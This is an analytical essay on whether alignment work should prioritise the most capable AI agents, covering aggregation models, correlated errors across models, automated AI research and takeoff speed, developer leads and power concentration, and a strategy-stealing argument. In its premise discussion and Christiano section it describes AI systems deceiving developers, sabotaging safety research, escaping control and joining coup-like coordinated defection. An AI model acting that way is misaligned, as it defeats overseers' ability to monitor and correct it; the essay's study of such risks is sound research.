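# Should Alignment Effort Focus on the Most Capable AI Agents? How a Few Systems Could Decide Aggregate Outcomes

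## The argument for aligning the most capable agents first, and what it assumes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably attempt what the people they serve intend. This work takes skilled researchers, money and computing power, and there is not enough of these to examine every system in use, from small models that run on a laptop to the few most advanced, so someone has to choose which to examine first. One answer is to start with the most capable agents, also called frontier agents. On this view, these few agents will have most of the influence over what happens, and if they behave as intended, the faults of all the others matter much less.

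The argument for aligning the most capable agents first depends on how much each agent contributes to aggregate outcomes. Prices, election results and the balance of power between states all result from many decisions. If thousands of independent systems contribute equally to such an outcome, the most capable has no more influence than the least capable. If a few systems have most of the influence, aligning those few largely determines the outcome. Even then, they may have gained their influence by being cheap, early or already installed rather than by being capable.

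### Models, copies and agents

Capability is how well an AI system achieves goals across tasks, on tests or in the world. A system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what the people it serves intend. A system can have either quality without the other, so a very capable one may still pursue the wrong thing. An aggregate outcome is the combined result of many decisions, such as a price, a vote, a convention or the distribution of power.

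The word "system" is more ambiguous. A model is one set of weights, the numbers that a developer fixes by training. A copy is one running instance of a model. An agent is a copy with tools and a task. A bank might run a total of 5,000 copies of two models. Most only answer customers' questions, but 800 have tools and the authority to trade. The bank then depends on two systems if one counts models, 800 if one counts agents, and 5,000 if one counts copies.

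Which count is useful depends on what one wants to change. Training changes weights, so a correction to a model can reach every copy that its developer runs. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone may download the trained weights and keep running the old version. Permissions belong to agents, so a bank that wanted to limit its trading losses would start with the 800 agents. Each copy uses computing power, so the available computing power limits how much work a model can do at once. Anyone who claims that a few systems will decide an outcome therefore has to specify whether they mean models, agents or copies.

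### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument for putting the most capable agents first rests on these claims:

1. The power to cause or prevent large harm rises with capability.
2. Few systems are at the top.
3. Those few hold most of the influence over aggregate outcomes.
4. Aligned strong systems can restrain weaker misaligned ones.
5. Safety effort is scarce, and methods that work on the strongest systems carry over to the rest.

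For premise 1, the forum essay *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes three mechanisms. First, misalignment itself becomes more likely. A system that can reason at length without people being able to read its reasoning has more room to deceive its developers undetected, and the essay forecasts that capability will come increasingly from training on long tasks and from designs that hide more of the reasoning. Second, people give a more useful system more work, wider permissions and less checking, so anything it does wrong can affect more. Third, a more capable system is more likely to succeed at sabotaging safety research unnoticed, escaping its developer's control or out-competing humanity for power. These are all hard, and a weak system that tried them would fail.

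The essay also gives rough estimates of the risk at a company that makes no particular effort against hidden misalignment. It rates the risk from an AI that triples the pace of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for an AI that multiplies the pace by ten, and 25% for one just able to do all of AI research without people. These are one person's guesses, and the essay labels them very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, though, risk grows a hundredfold from the first of these AIs to the last, which is the kind of steep increase premise 1 requires.

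This supports only part of the argument. Exposure depends on what people permit, so a moderately capable system with access to everything may be more dangerous than a highly capable one kept in isolation. The essay also deals with causing harm, so the other half of premise 1, that capable systems are better at preventing it, needs its own argument. A more serious problem is that if misalignment becomes more likely as capability rises, the systems that would act as guards under premise 4 are the ones that most need guarding. One use the essay gives for capability tests is to identify which weaker models a developer may treat as trusted when setting up controls. Under that approach, weaker models monitor stronger ones, which is the reverse of premise 4.

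Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for models, because few sets of weights are at or near the best performance at any time. It may well be false for agents, since a developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of its best model. Restricting the argument to models avoids this problem, but the argument then has to treat those copies as a single system. Whether they behave as one is an empirical question.

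The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the least obvious. In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems "of all sorts of shapes and sizes", some simple enough for people to understand, write most code, make most trades, and design and run factories and data centres. Influence in such a world might be spread very widely, but Christiano expected that over time a smaller and smaller share of these systems would be enough to disempower humanity. He thought that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of the day turned on them at once, but that it would become more and more plausible for the most sophisticated systems to disempower humanity on their own. On his account, premise 3 becomes true gradually, and only if people keep handing over work to AI systems.

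Christiano also accepted premise 4, but he found a limit to it. In his scenario, one AI system that behaves badly is generally not a problem, because other systems would oppose it, report it to people, or let people correct it. Even his hopeful scenarios include a step in which "good AI keeps bad AI in check". But he worried that the smartest systems might all have the same fault. He compared the result to a coup, which has two stable states: either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it does not, or every system joins in because it expects the others to do the same. A shock such as a war could tip the world from the first state into the second. The systems that keep others in check must therefore be strong enough to do so and also unlikely to fail at the same moment, and for the same reason, as the systems they watch.

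Premise 5 has an economic half and a technical half. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) addresses the economic half. Computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent are rivalrous, meaning that one project's use of them leaves less for another. But any number of developers can use a research result without using it up, and advances in fields such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) tend to spread even where intellectual property delays them. However, safety techniques are often closely tied to techniques that raise capability, which gives rival countries a reason to keep them private. The technical half needs separate support, because the fact that knowledge can spread does not show that a method tuned on the strongest model will work on a smaller one with a different design, or that whoever runs the smaller one will bother to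 apply it.

### Best, sum or weakest

Whether the premises support the conclusion depends on how individual contributions combine to produce an outcome. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good may equal the smallest or the largest individual contribution rather than the sum. The weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the amount, applies to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. The best-shot rule, under which the largest does, applies when there is one overwhelming prize and anybody's effort could secure it. Varian gave the standard illustration in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If a city's safety depends on the strength of its one wall, the builders' total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the laziest builder's effort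 determines the outcome. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

With AI, an outcome can depend on the most capable system, the sum of all systems' actions, or the weakest link. Once one system finds a fix for a software flaw and its owner publishes it, the fix protects everyone, so the most capable system decides the outcome. The extreme case of this is a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. A market price depends on the sum of all orders, so each trader's influence is proportional to the size of its orders. The release of a dangerous pathogen depends on the weakest link, because one system willing and able to help is enough, however well the others behave.

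The argument works if the aggregate outcome is a weighted sum in which the most capable systems hold most of the weight, which is premise 3. It also works if the outcome depends on the best system (a best-shot problem). It fails if the outcome depends on the weakest system (a weakest-link problem), because effort should then go to the least safe system able to do the harm, which may be old or obscure. Premise 4 is meant to address this case. If strong aligned systems can stop what weak misaligned ones attempt, the weakest-link problem becomes a best-shot one. Focusing on the most capable systems is also right when only they can do the harm, but then every one of them has to be safe, and aligning most of them is no use.

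The rule also determines who should be liable for failures. In Varian's model, when reliability depends on total effort, it is efficient to make whoever can reduce the chance of failure at the lowest cost liable. When reliability depends on the weakest link, strict liability is inadequate, and a court has to set a standard of care that everyone must meet. Varian also found that reliability rises with the number of contributors under the total-effort rule and falls under the weakest-link rule, so growth in the number of AI agents could make outcomes more or less reliable. According to Hirshleifer, the best-shot rule worsens the tendency to provide too little of a public good, while the weakest-link rule moderates it.

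The best-shot case also assumes that somebody can recognise the best contribution. If the group's decision process cannot identify a strong aligned system, having one in the group seems to add little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 agents on 13 fairly small open-weight models, usually with every member of a team running on the same model. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, averaged over the models. In teams of 30, at least one member was right on 54.4% of the problems. But when the agents answered directly and then voted, the team captured almost none of that gain, because the vote selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Teams that mixed different models did no better on such problems than their strongest member.

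### The weighted sum

The sum is the case where "a few systems hold most of the influence" can be made exact. The economist Todd Sandler (2023) lists the weighted sum as a separate way of combining contributions, apart from plain summation, and the weights are what matter here. Let there be N systems, and let system i have the influence share wᵢ, the fraction of the outcome's weight that it holds. The shares add up to 1. If xᵢ is what system i does, the outcome is

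w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N.

Now suppose that each system deviates from what people intend by a random amount with standard deviation s, and that any two deviations have correlation c. If c is 0 the systems err independently, and if c is 1 they err together. The variance of the outcome has two parts. Each system contributes its own variance times the square of its share, and these contributions total s²H, where H is the sum of the squared shares. H is the concentration index: it is 1 when one system holds everything and 1/N when N systems are equal. The pairs of different systems contribute the rest. Because the shares add up to 1, the products of different shares total 1 − H, so the pairs add s²c(1 − H). Putting the parts together and taking the square root gives

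standard deviation of the outcome = s × √(c + (1 − c)H).

A collection of n equal, independent systems would deviate by s/√n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of systems, the number of equal, independent ones that would produce the same variability:

effective number = 1 / (c + (1 − c)H).

Three examples show what the formula does.

| Population | H | c | Outcome deviates by | Effective number |
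|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal, independent agents | 0.001 | 0 | 0.03 s | 1,000 |
| One agent with 40% of the weight, 999 sharing the rest equally, all independent | 0.160 | 0 | 0.40 s | 6.2 |
| 1,000 equal agents with correlated deviations | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.55 s | 3.3 |

With a thousand equal and independent agents, individual faults almost cancel. If one agent has 40% of the weight, the outcome swings thirteen times as far, and that agent accounts for 99.8% of the variance. If all the agents have equal weight but their faults have a correlation of 0.3, the outcome swings further still. A few systems can therefore dominate an outcome through size or through similarity. With both a 40% agent and a correlation of 0.3, the outcome deviates by 0.64 s, where s is a single agent's typical deviation. Two or three equal, independent agents would produce a similar deviation.

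The formula measures variance, but misalignment may instead be a consistent bias. If every system is biased in the same direction by an amount b, the outcome is also biased by b, whatever the systems' shares. Correcting the agent with a 40% share then removes only 40% of the bias, compared with 99.8% of the variance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a shared bias when they had their agents make rough numerical estimates. About 87% of the squared error was bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question, and averaging a team's answers reduced the error by only about 6%. The formula is also linear, so it cannot describe an outcome that changes suddenly once enough systems push it in the same direction.

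### Size

The size effect has a well-known precedent in economics. Economists long had a simple reason to ignore single firms when explaining booms and recessions. If a million equal firms each had output that varied independently by 12% a year, their total would vary by only 0.012%, far less than the 1% or so seen in actual economies. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this reasoning fails because firm sizes follow a power law, with a few giants and a vast number of small businesses. In the case that best fits the United States, known as Zipf's law, variability shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N as the number of firms, N, grows, rather than 1/√N as it would with equal firms. Leaving constants aside, these factors are about 1/14 and 1/1,000 for a million firms.

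Gabaix's basic equation sets c = 0 in the formula above, so the economy's volatility is a firm's volatility times the square root of H. For the United States in 2008, he put that square root at 5.3%, the value that about 360 equal firms would give, although the country has several million firms. With a firm volatility of 12%, the predicted volatility of the economy is 0.63%, before any of the mechanisms that amplify it. When Gabaix tested the idea on historical data, shocks specific to the 100 largest firms appeared to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

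That is a strong result for a hundred firms, but it leaves about two thirds to everything else, and a hundred is not very few. Single firms come close to deciding an outcome only in small economies with one giant, such as Finland in 2000, where Nokia accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the growth in national output. Researchers would need to measure case by case whether influence among AI systems is as unequal as size among firms. The formula also doesn't explain why a share is large. A system may hold 40% of the weight because it is the best, or because it came with software that everyone already had.

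Gabaix wrote that when Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its percentage variance does not halve, because the new shops inherit the shocks that hit Walmart as a whole. This part of his model fits AI unusually well. Running twice as many copies of an AI model increases its share of the outcome but does little to make its faults cancel.

### Similarity

Different models also resemble one another, though less than copies of one model do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For nine equal judges, that gives an effective number of 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of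 the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" are views that a fair number of people share. Even so, the correlation of 0.3 in the table is a moderate assumption.

The correlation also seems to rise with capability. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed from each model's trades the part that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, more strongly for pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Because of this shared behavior, diversifying across models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. One limitation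 is that seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

Similarity among agents can help or harm, depending on what they share. As Ross and colleagues replaced traders who acted at random in a simulated market with copies of a single language model, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. They then gave every copy the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. If all the copies could be made to share alignment, their similarity would be an advantage.

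This changes what "align the strongest first" can achieve. Aligning a single system is the obvious remedy when that system dominates through size, though the largest system may not be the most capable. But if many systems dominate because they are similar, aligning any one of them achieves almost nothing, and the correction has to reach whatever they have in common. One developer can make that correction if the systems share a model. The two studies' findings differ on how often that is the case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, whereas Ross and colleagues found that a shared provider made no significant difference after controlling for capability. If Ross and colleagues are right, the developer of the best model cannot remove the common error alone, and every developer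 near the top has to be involved.

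## One developer pulling far ahead through automated AI research

Aligning the most capable agents first makes most sense if one developer's systems outclass all others. Most accounts of how this could happen rely on automated AI research. In these accounts, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work faster, and the developer that starts first widens its lead.

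### Local or spread-out takeoff

Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared the length of the takeoff, the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them, with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes Bostrom as uncertain about the speed but as finding a transition of days or weeks plausible.

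The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated the question on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which a single project learns how to make an AI improve itself and goes from unimportant to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson expected a takeoff spread across the economy, because he thought progress comes from many small innovations that firms copy, buy and sell. They disagreed about how fast takeoff would be and how widely improvements would spread. If rivals can copy each advance within weeks, they all speed up together and none gets far ahead.

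Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, argued in a 2019 forum post that even a slow takeoff could give one actor a decisive lead. When technology advances faster, a year's lead gives a larger technological advantage. A takeoff lasting several years could therefore still be dangerous if the leader stayed a year or so ahead throughout.

### The research loop

Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, modelled the process with computing power held fixed. In their model, AI systems do research that improves AI software, meaning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and everything else that raises performance without adding chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or faster or more capable ones. These researchers then make the next round of improvements.

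Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can do all the research at one company, which they define as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour then rises 900-fold, but the pace of progress rises much less, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and even very fast ones have to wait for experiments to run. In a simple economic model using their middle values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems might already have made the easier discoveries.

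Progress after this first jump depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

Suppose a company has put in 100 units of research so far and *r* is exactly 1. The next doubling of software takes another 100 units, the one after that 200, and the third 400. But each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the amount of work needed, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, the work needed grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows down even if the first jump was large.

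The formula in the model is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where *p* measures how much additional research labour still helps, and comes to about 0.3 at the authors' middle values. With their median of 1.2 for *r*, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. With their highest value, 3.6, it takes 14% less, and with their lowest, 0.4, it takes 37% more. At the median, then, the initial jump does most of the work. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days from the start.

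Acceleration also ends, because there is a limit to how much performance software can get out of given hardware. They guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before it reaches that limit, and they assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as it does. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

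Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one. These figures apply once AI can do all the research and do not indicate when that will happen. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the company does not stop to check safety or to let people understand what its systems have done.

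### How firm the estimate of returns is

Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters a great deal, and the median of 1.2 comes from a long chain of adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start from historical data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new, larger hardware that nobody had yet designed algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time.

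The second step relies heavily on judgement. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the rest of the chain unchanged gives an *r* of about 1.0, which is the dividing line. The authors call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Their broader conclusion, that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, is less sensitive to *r* because it depends largely on the initial jump.

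### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a rapid takeoff is that ideas need testing, and tests require chips. A company with a million AI researchers and its old stock of chips could have far more ideas than it could test. The Forethought model partly accounts for this, which is one reason 900 times as much labour yields a speed-up of 15 times or less. But it assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for scarce computing power. If the two are instead strong complements, like drivers and lorries, adding researchers eventually contributes almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to estimate how well one substitutes for the other was inconclusive.

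Davidson and Houlden have several replies. The most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with companies' computing power, so companies have not been able to run more of these experiments. Progress therefore has not depended on running ever more of them. Improvements made after the main training run also rely less on large experiments. When the *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, the researchers expected progress to be only 40% slower. These replies suggest that a shortage of chips would slow the loop without stopping it, although the last one relies on guesses about conditions the researchers have never worked in.

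The replies do not fully answer a second version of the objection. Some research suggests that new algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also note that developers may have favoured algorithms that help at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for other kinds.

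The loop can also stall because AI is good at only part of the research. Suppose that training requires two processes, and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If each uses half the compute at the start, cutting that process's compute to zero only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends once the unimproved process uses nearly all the compute.

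They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Progress might accelerate on tasks a computer can check, such as writing faster code or proving theorems, while skills that depend on messy real-world data improve slowly. Such a developer would be far ahead on the capabilities that speed up AI research but might have only a modest lead in the ones that give it influence over markets or governments.

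### How strong the loop is now

AI already does part of AI research, so it may be possible to measure the feedback loop before anyone fully automates the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the increase in effective research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms.

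They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Between those two releases, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point. Passing the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same period.

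The paper concludes, from rough inputs, that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Its estimate of 1 for the return to research assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. One estimate it cites is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% that Anthropic's engineers reported. But the paper considers the fourfold gain behind that 9% very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a gain of 2 over the same interval would be only 4% a point. The loop therefore passes the threshold only with the high figures for both algorithms and productivity.

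Data on how much research AI performs look more dramatic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a 28 September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Jakub Pachocki, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and others. According to the summary, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

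AI can do a large share of research work without making research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the actual gain may be larger. Still, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

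That finding is reassuring about the present but a weak guide to the future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another paper from September 2026, uses a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of research. The paper points out that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid for other reasons, such as more chips. A developer could therefore enter the self-amplifying phase without rivals, or even its own managers, being able to tell from the overall pace of progress.

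Experts disagree about what to infer from this evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that an expert workshop in July 2025 heard both main views. Some observers think that fully automated research is on the way, while others regard the use of AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the probability of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an unusually close view of the evidence and a stake in the industry. The paper he signed with Pachocki and the others is more cautious. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. It also acknowledges that hardware limits, the difficulty of complete automation and diminishing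 returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Automation and acceleration are thus separate forecasts. The think tank IFP separated the two in 2026 when it assessed a letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but much less understanding of how much automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

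### What a three-month lead is worth

Every developer that automated its research would speed up, so acceleration alone does not show that one of them would dominate. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems.

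If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's system is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. With a three-month lead, it is about 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and about 90 times as capable if capability doubles every two weeks. Suppose the leader has four rivals whose systems are as capable as each other, all five systems make independent errors, and influence is proportional to capability. The formula for the effective number of systems then gives the following results.

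| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Leader's influence share | Effective number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times | 30% | 4.7 |
| One month | 8 times | 67% | 2.1 |
| Two weeks | 90 times | 96% | 1.1 |

Aligning the leading system addresses less than a third of the total influence in the first case and nearly all of it in the last. The last row's doubling time of two weeks is somewhat longer than the 11 days implied by Forethought's median estimate for software, so that row is within the range of serious forecasts.

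The calculation assumes that influence is proportional to capability, which probably overstates how quickly power would follow. In Forethought's model, a doubling of software means that the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. A factor of 90 therefore means 90 times as much research labour, but not necessarily 90 times as much influence over a market or an army. Influence also requires customers, legal authority, factories and chips, which do not double every two weeks. A rival with weaker software but several times as many chips could make up part of the difference.

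The gap also takes time to open. When the leader moves from a four-month to a two-week doubling, it is only 1.7 times ahead. One month later it is about 6 times ahead, and it reaches the factor of 90 only after three months, when its rival makes the same transition. Meanwhile, rivals could hire the leader's staff, work out its methods or steal its model, and a government could step in. Each of these would shorten *L*. If the rival were only two weeks behind, the advantage would be a factor of two even at the faster pace.

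The gap also closes eventually if software has a ceiling. A rival that follows the same path three months behind reaches the ceiling three months after the leader, and the two are then level. If progress has already begun to slow, the gap shrinks sooner. A temporary advantage becomes decisive only if the leader uses it to secure something lasting, such as control of the chip supply, a military advantage or the power to stop its rivals from continuing.

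So far, no developer has turned its lead into a larger one. On Epoch's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Being ahead evidently did little to help companies stay ahead during that period, which fits the finding that the research loop was still below its threshold. But the index can only rank models that Epoch can assess. If a company kept its best system for internal research, its lead could grow without changing the top of the public ranking.

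Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors share Cotra's concern. According to GovAI, they warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. A rival that expected to lose permanently in three months would have reason to act before then, so the leader might face sabotage or attack while its advantage was still small.

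### Aligned with whom

If one company pulled this far ahead, most of the premises behind aligning the strongest systems first would be true. A single model would hold most of the influence because of its capability, although it would also need enough chips to run many copies. No weaker system could stop it. Cotra imagines people having to rely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude. People could no longer hope that several good systems might keep a bad one in check, as Christiano's more optimistic scenarios require.

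Getting alignment right would matter most early on. The first model to run the research by itself would help build its successor, which would build the next, and a fault missed at the start could persist through many generations within months. Pachocki and his co-authors expect that humans might have little or no oversight of research at that stage. Effort should therefore go to the most capable system before the takeoff, even if the company has not released it, because tests on public models would come too late or cover the wrong model.

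But alignment alone would not make the outcome good. The system might serve a chief executive and a few colleagues. Cotra points out that police and armed forces might come to depend entirely on the leading company's AI. If that AI were loyal to the company, she writes, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. A perfectly aligned system could contribute to either outcome, or help a small group take political power.

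Cotra proposes two remedies. The first would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. Both need a third party to check that companies comply.

The first remedy deals with exclusive access, but timing would limit its effect. If capability doubled every two weeks and a company tested each model for a month before selling it, the company would have a system more than four times as capable by the time of the sale. It could also run far more copies than most buyers could afford. And if the model were misaligned, selling it widely would spread the same fault to every customer. The second remedy deals with loyalty directly, and it would still work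 if one company stayed far ahead. But law is often slow and ambiguous, and a government that controlled both the law and the company could change what the model obeys. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation more likely than an all-powerful company. Nationalisation would move the problem from the chief executive to the head of government.

A more obvious solution would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to engineer, and she sees a tension with safety. In a closer race, each company has less slack to work on alignment and control, because any delay would lose it the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about states in 2024. He argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety and that a tight race was the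 most dangerous situation.

How large this trade-off is depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every four months, a company that is three months ahead can use two of them for safety work and still keep a small lead. If capability doubles every two weeks, a three-month lead still leaves time for caution, but the company would gain enormous power if it pressed on instead. Competition and caution are therefore hardest to combine when progress is fastest, which is also when the leader's alignment matters most.

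Some proposals therefore try to limit how fast capabilities grow. The September 2026 paper lists such a speed limit among its policy options, along with auditors inside the leading companies. Kokotajlo now wants the United States and China to ban rapid intelligence explosions under an agreement that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If capabilities doubled every four months, a developer three months behind the leader would still have a system about 60% as capable.

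## An unaligned minority with one per cent of the world's resources

A developer that pulled far ahead would decide the outcome because nobody could match its systems. The argument for aligning the strongest first can also be tested by considering an unaligned AI that starts with hardly any influence. In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99%. He asked whether humans could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up going to things they like. If so, a few unaligned systems would do little damage, and nobody would need to find and fix every one.

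### Why 99% might stay 99%

The case for a hopeful answer comes from a short mathematical argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize among the players. The game is "unit-sum", meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. It is also symmetric, so a player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. Some unknown fact about the world may affect which actions do well.

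Now suppose the unaligned AI is one of a hundred equal groups of players, and the humans divide into the other 99. Each human group chooses its actions at random, independently of the other groups, with the same probabilities as the AI. The shares add up to 1, so by symmetry each group's expected share is 1%, and the humans together expect 99%. The humans do not need to know the unknown fact, because copying the AI gives them the benefit of whatever it knows.

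Taylor proved the general result that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation, provided it knows the other side's policy. The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. Taylor also showed that some games let a majority take nearly everything. For example, if the prize goes to whoever names the most popular number, a majority can secretly agree on a random number that outsiders can only guess.

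Taylor's theorem guarantees the humans' average share of the future. In a game where one group wins everything, each of the hundred groups has a 1% chance of winning, and the humans' expected share is still 99%. The theorem covers both a 1% chance of losing the whole future and the certain loss of a hundredth of it, though these are very different.

Taylor saw a difficulty with the copying. How an agent can gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location, so an action in her model has to represent a rule for choosing a strategy based on those circumstances. She wrote that it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such a rule.

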